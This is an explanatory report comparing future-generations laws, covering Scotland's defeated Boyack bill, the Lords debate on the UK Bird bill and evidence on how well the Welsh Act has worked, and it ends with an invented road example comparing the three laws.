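The paper concluded that a commissioner would have the greatest impact and cost the most. The organisations that commissioned the paper were campaigning for the law but did not insist on a commissioner. Carnegie UK told MSPs they should seriously consider another model if it would help the bill pass. The paper recommended combining several models in the long term.

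The most developed alternative was to give the work to Audit Scotland. The paper estimated that this would cost £200,000 to £250,000 a year, about a third of the cost of the cheapest version of the commissioner's office. The children's commissioner thought this was likely to be the most effective option, because auditors already examine how public bodies spend their money. But Audit Scotland had not agreed the figure, and warned that extra duties without extra funding could weaken its existing work. Auditors would also struggle to advise bodies and then judge them impartially. Boyack had considered all six models and said the change would not speed up without a commissioner.

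Bell suggested moving money from day-to-day spending into capital projects instead of creating new institutions. The shift would be simple to measure, but capital spending is a poor guide to what helps future generations. It includes a new road but excludes most of the cost of teaching children or preventing illness.

### The vote

The committee published its report on 19 December 2025. All its members supported the bill's aims, but a majority recommended that it go no further. A minority saw a strong argument for letting it proceed to Stage 2, where MSPs could have amended it. The committee also asked the Government who would provide guidance and oversight without a commissioner.

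On 22 January 2026 MSPs rejected the bill's general principles by 91 votes to 25, with 13 not voting, according to the Scottish Parliament. Pickering reported in *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill* that the SNP voted against it despite its manifesto promise. The party had won 64 seats in 2021, so at least 27 of the votes against must have come from outside it. Boyack told the chamber that the Deputy First Minister had assured her the Government would work constructively on the bill. Afterwards she accused the Government of kicking the issue "into the long grass".

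The government's resistance might have been enough to defeat the bill, but the size of the defeat shows that the bill had also failed to win over many opposition MSPs. Boyack had needed 18 signatures to introduce it, and more than two years later it received only 25 votes.

### What the next Parliament inherited

In February 2026 ministers published their plan for the National Performance Framework. They proposed to replace its 11 outcomes with six: Connected, Healthy, Prosperous, Secure, Skilled and Sustainable. They might also rename the framework, perhaps as "Scotland's Wellbeing Framework". They would choose the new indicators later from data that public bodies already collect, because 11 of the 81 current indicators still had no data five years after ministers set them.

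The shorter list should be easier to remember, but the old outcomes failed mainly because public bodies and ministers did not use them. Ministers said they would have to "fundamentally rethink" how they hold organisations to account. The Deputy First Minister sent the plan to 15 parliamentary committees, and only the Social Justice and Social Security Committee replied. Weeks after the Boyack bill fell, the committee asked ministers to consider independent oversight and to learn from the Welsh law.

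The Government left its final proposal to the Parliament elected in May 2026. In March, SPICe Spotlight expected a debate after the summer recess. Ministers had told the committee they did not oppose legislation in principle but wanted to finish the reform first. The committee asked them to set a date for judging whether the new framework was working, and to consider other measures if it was not.

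The committee also suggested that the new Parliament consider giving one of its committees an explicit remit for future generations. This would need neither a new law nor a new watchdog, so the rule against commissioners would not prevent it. But such a committee could only question ministers and public bodies about the long term, not put them under a legal duty to plan for it.

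## Would a UK commissioner make government plan further ahead?

The Welsh evidence suggests that a UK commissioner would probably make government plan a little further ahead. The Welsh Act has changed how many public bodies talk and plan, but auditors and a Senedd committee have found much less change in what those bodies do. Supporters of the Bird bill thought stronger legal duties would close that gap. Opponents thought the UK government already planned ahead, or that elected politicians should decide how much weight to give the future without a new watchdog.

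The fullest argument took place in the House of Lords on 25 June 2021, when 36 peers debated the bill for more than two hours. Their speeches are in Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament.

### People who cannot vote yet

People who will be born in 2050 cannot vote, lobby or sue today. A minister who spends money on their behalf takes the blame for the cost now, and a successor gets the credit. Baroness Bull, a crossbencher, listed other pressures against planning ahead, including annual budgets and incomplete data. Supporters of the bill concluded that somebody independent should speak for future people and keep doing so when the government changes.

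Lord Moylan, a Conservative, called the bill "avowedly anti-democratic". He objected to a passage in Bird's explanatory notes which, as he read it, explained why democracy could not be trusted. He also denied that voters and markets neglect the future. He pointed out that earlier generations built sewers and bridges, and that Victorian investors paid for railways that took decades to earn their money back.

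Moylan's charge goes too far. The Commission could have gone to court, but ministers and public bodies would still have set the goals and objectives. His examples are also easy cases, because the Victorians themselves benefited from the sewers and railways. Governments find it much harder to act when people alive today would pay and only later generations would gain.

The political scientist Graham Smith takes the democratic worry more seriously. In *Enhancing the Legitimacy of Offices for Future Generations* (2020), he argues that these offices are politically fragile and should involve the public in their work, especially through panels of randomly selected citizens. The Bird bill's citizens' panel resembles this idea. Israel's commissioner could delay legislation, and two academics said in evidence to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that this power led politicians to scrap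 the post after a single term.

### Binding later parliaments

Lord Lilley, a former Conservative cabinet minister, thought such laws were futile because "we cannot bind future Parliaments". He was right that a later Parliament could abolish the Commission. But a law binds ministers until Parliament repeals it, and repeal requires a public debate and a vote.

The Climate Change Act 2008 sets legal targets for emissions, and an independent committee reports on progress. Lord Watson told peers that the committee had just given the government nine out of ten for its targets and less than four for its efforts to meet them. The committee could not make the government close that gap, and neither could a commissioner with only advisory powers.

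Lilley also asked why poor people today should make sacrifices for richer people tomorrow. He said that even on the most pessimistic assumptions in the Stern review of the economics of climate change, people in developing countries would be six times richer in a century. This is a serious argument, but an average does not show who misses out on growth, and money cannot replace everything. Lord Bourne, a Conservative who backed the bill, recalled the Prime Minister of Tuvalu telling him that the ocean would overwhelm his country.

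Lilley accepted the principle of protecting future generations but denied that it needed a law. He complained that ministers had broken the principle by closing schools during the pandemic to protect older people. A commissioner might well have questioned ministers about the closures.

### What the Treasury already does

Lord True, the minister, told peers that policymakers already considered the future. He pointed to the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging whether public spending is worthwhile.

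The Green Book counts future benefits but discounts them, giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Lord Whitty, a Labour peer, said the official rate had usually been about 8 per cent a year from the 1970s to the 2010s. At that rate, £100 of benefit in 50 years' time counts as about £2 today. He overstated the rate for the later years, because the Treasury cut it to 3.5 per cent in 2003, with a slightly lower rate for years beyond the first 30. At these lower rates, the same £100 counts as about £20. The choice of rate can therefore decide whether a flood barrier or a new wood looks worth paying for.

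Good analysis also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Bourne told peers that a government exercise in 2016 had simulated a flu pandemic and found that the country had too few ventilators, but no action followed. That shortage, at least, should not have surprised anyone, although Lord Flight, who opposed the Bird bill, had argued that Covid showed that the biggest events take governments by surprise. The bill would have made departments publish plans for risks like this, but a published plan would not have guaranteed funding.

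Lord True also feared that members serving for seven years "may embed a particular view of the future", and that departments would leave the thinking to the Commission. The Welsh Commissioner often loses arguments, as in the recent one over roads, but the Commission would have had more influence because it could go to court. The second worry looks weaker, since the Welsh office is far too small to do other bodies' thinking for them.

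Some bodies in Wales sideline long-term thinking. Peter Davies, a former sustainable development commissioner, told the Senedd committee that they comply with the Act through a process separate from their ordinary planning.

### Paperwork

Lord Walney, a former Labour MP, supported the bill's aim but doubted that its impact assessments would work. He called such assessments "a blunt tool" even when officials have clear data, and thought they could add bureaucracy to overstretched bodies without improving results. Lord Shipley, a Liberal Democrat, replied that equality and environmental assessments do make a difference, though he gave no examples.

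The Welsh evidence mostly supports Walney's view. The Welsh Local Government Association told the Senedd committee that public bodies produce the reports the Act requires, but that people often ignore them. The Vale of Glamorgan Council complained that preparing the local well-being assessment and plan takes up nearly half of each five-year cycle. These documents each cover a whole area, while the Bird bill's assessments would have covered individual proposals, so there would have been many more assessments to prepare.

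Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the Senedd who helped scrutinise the original bill, warned in 2025 that the Act risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", according to the Caerphilly Observer. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, calls the worst cases "future-generations washing", in which a body uses the language of the Act while working against it.

An assessment can still help people outside the organisation. If a council has to publish the long-term costs of a scheme before approving it, the scheme's opponents do not have to work them out themselves.

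### Should the courts enforce it?

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice who had chaired a commission on justice in Wales, told peers that the duties in the Welsh Act might be too vague to enforce and that the Act lacked a proper way to enforce them. He welcomed the Bird bill because it offered a route to the High Court and because the bill's Commission could make recommendations specific enough for a judge to apply. Without "independently enforceable duties", he said, short-term interests and electoral pressures would win.

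Lord True found it "hard to see how legal enforceability would work in practice". Whether a court could enforce an objective depends on what the public body has promised. A judge could decide whether a department had cut child poverty to a given figure by a given date, but could not sensibly rule on whether it had made the country more resilient. Public bodies would therefore have had good reason to keep their objectives vague.

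Thomas was right that the Welsh law is weak. Food Sense Wales, a charity, told the Senedd committee that campaigners had tried and failed to use the Act against planning decisions on fast food outlets. Jane Hutt, then the responsible minister, said the Welsh Government had chosen not to give people legally enforceable rights under it.

Many people who know the Act well still prefer persuasion to enforcement, including the Auditor General and Jane Davidson, the former minister who first championed the law. NHS bodies feared that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with a culture of compliance. Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, broadly agreed, but wanted the power to go to court when a body failed to comply with the results of a formal review.

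By March 2026 the office had used its formal review power only twice, both times under Howe. She said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action. The Institute of Welsh Affairs thought it unclear whether the reviews themselves had changed anything. The committee heard fairly evenly divided views on enforcement and took a middle course, suggesting that the Commissioner might bring legal challenges.

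### Did the Act stop the roads?

Supporters of the Act often point to transport. In the Lords debate, Lord Wigley of Plaid Cymru passed on a claim from the Senedd member Delyth Jewell that the Act had made ministers think carefully before spending more on roads. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, said a newly announced freeze on road building in Wales was "a practical demonstration" of what such a law could do.

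The best-known case is the M4 relief road, a proposed motorway around Newport. *A U-turn too far* (Black, 2026) reports that Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, cancelled it in 2019 because of its cost and its effect on the environment. The environmental reason fits the Act well, but the cost alone might have been enough to stop the road, and a government worried about emissions could have cancelled it without the Act. Howe and other witnesses told the Senedd committee that it is hard to show that the Act caused a particular decision.

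Jewell also credited the Act with the Welsh Government's declaration of a climate emergency in 2019. This is weak evidence, because Scotland's First Minister and the House of Commons declared one within days of Wales, and neither was bound by a future generations law.

Ministers are again considering a new road, although the Act has not changed. In October 2026 the new Plaid Cymru government ruled out the old route but announced an 18-month study of "roads-based" options, which could include a new motorway (Ames, *In search of the least best solution*, 2026). It also restarted design work on a third crossing to Anglesey (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road*, 2026).

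The Commissioner, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). Two weeks later Welsh Labour, which had cancelled the M4 relief road, called in the Senedd for work to begin on one (Groves, 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*).

Ministers have not approved a new motorway and may never do so. But the two parties reopened the matter easily, so the Act can hardly have settled it in 2019. The Act gave opponents of the road a better argument, and Drakeford, then First Minister, was willing to listen to it.

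### What the auditors found

The Auditor General's staff examine every public body under the Act, so they have the widest view of how it works. Audit Wales' *No time to lose*, published in April 2025, found that the Act was changing conversations, long-term planning and some everyday decisions. But some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought, and the Auditor General singled out the health service as having "some way to go". He concluded that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended".

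The Senedd committee reached much the same view in March 2026. Walker told it that Wales was not on track to meet its seven goals. Few of the nearly 350 members of the public who took part in the inquiry knew much about the Act. They liked it once they had heard what it was for, but many said that public bodies had consulted them and then ignored their views.

Covid, Brexit and the cost of living are fair excuses, because they all drew attention away from long-term plans. Hutt also said the government had always expected the change to take 20 years. Nobody knows how Welsh public bodies would have behaved without the Act. The Welsh Government commissioned a design for a full evaluation but left the decision on whether to go ahead until after the May 2026 election.

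Spending on prevention is a more direct test of the Commissioner's influence. Walker recommended that ministers set aside funds for prevention and increase them over time, and the Auditor General asked ministers to find other ways to encourage such spending. Ministers rejected the Auditor General's recommendation, saying that ring-fenced budgets would restrict local bodies and that spending on prevention is hard to separate from other spending. The Bird bill would have required every public body to separate the two each year.

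The small size of the office may explain some of the disappointing results. Calvin Jones thought it was too small to give detailed guidance. He told the Senedd committee that it had £1.6 million a year, though he later gave MSPs a figure of £4 million. If he is right about the guidance, Bird's estimate of £2 million a year for a Commission covering UK departments looks much too low.

The Senedd committee asked the next Welsh Government to review the Act quickly, produce draft findings by June 2027 and make any changes before the 2030 election. Whether to do so is now up to Plaid Cymru's ministers. The Commissioner's office has continued its work under them, and Future Generations Cymru's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), published in July, has a chapter on reaffirming Wales's commitment to the Act.

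### One road under three laws

In an invented example, a public body approves a bypass that will shorten journeys for ten years. Its own forecasts show that extra traffic will then fill the road, and that later taxpayers will face the repair bills and the effects of higher emissions. The table applies each law to this decision to show how much the powers differ.

| Step | Welsh Act | Bird bill (2021-22) | Boyack bill |
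|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval | The body must take account of the five ways of working | The body must publish an assessment looking at least 25 years ahead, or explain why it needs none | The body must have due regard to wellbeing and sustainable development |
| A resident objects | Can write to the Commissioner or seek judicial review | Can ask the Commission to investigate or go straight to court | Can write to the commissioner or seek judicial review |
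| The watchdog steps in | Reviews the body and makes recommendations | Reviews the body and makes recommendations, then can investigate whether it complied | Investigates, reports to Parliament and makes recommendations |
| The body refuses to change course | Must publish its reasons | Must publish its reasons, and may face a court order if it has failed in its duties | Must give its reasons in writing, if the commissioner requires a reply |

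Suppose a public body approved a road without considering its long-term costs. In Wales or Scotland, a resident's best option would be judicial review. A judge might cancel the approval, but the body could then consider the costs properly and approve the same road again. Under the Bird bill, the body would have broken the law by not doing an assessment, unless it had explained why it did not need one. The resident would have had a simpler case, and the court could have fined the body.

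If the body instead published the costs and still approved the road because drivers wanted relief from traffic, a judicial review in Wales would probably fail. The Commissioner could recommend cancelling the road, but the body could publish its reasons for refusing and building could begin. The Auditor General might criticise the decision later. In Scotland, the commissioner's report could have led MSPs to question ministers, but the body could still have gone ahead.

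Even the Bird bill would have let a body approve a harmful road, as long as it published a plan to reduce the harm. The Commission's best chance of a legal challenge would have come if the road had caused the body to miss one of its own objectives, such as a cut in transport emissions. That might not have become clear until years after the road opened, and the Commission would then have had to complete its review and investigation before going to court. The threat of court would have had most effect before the decision, while the body's lawyers could still ask for changes to the scheme.
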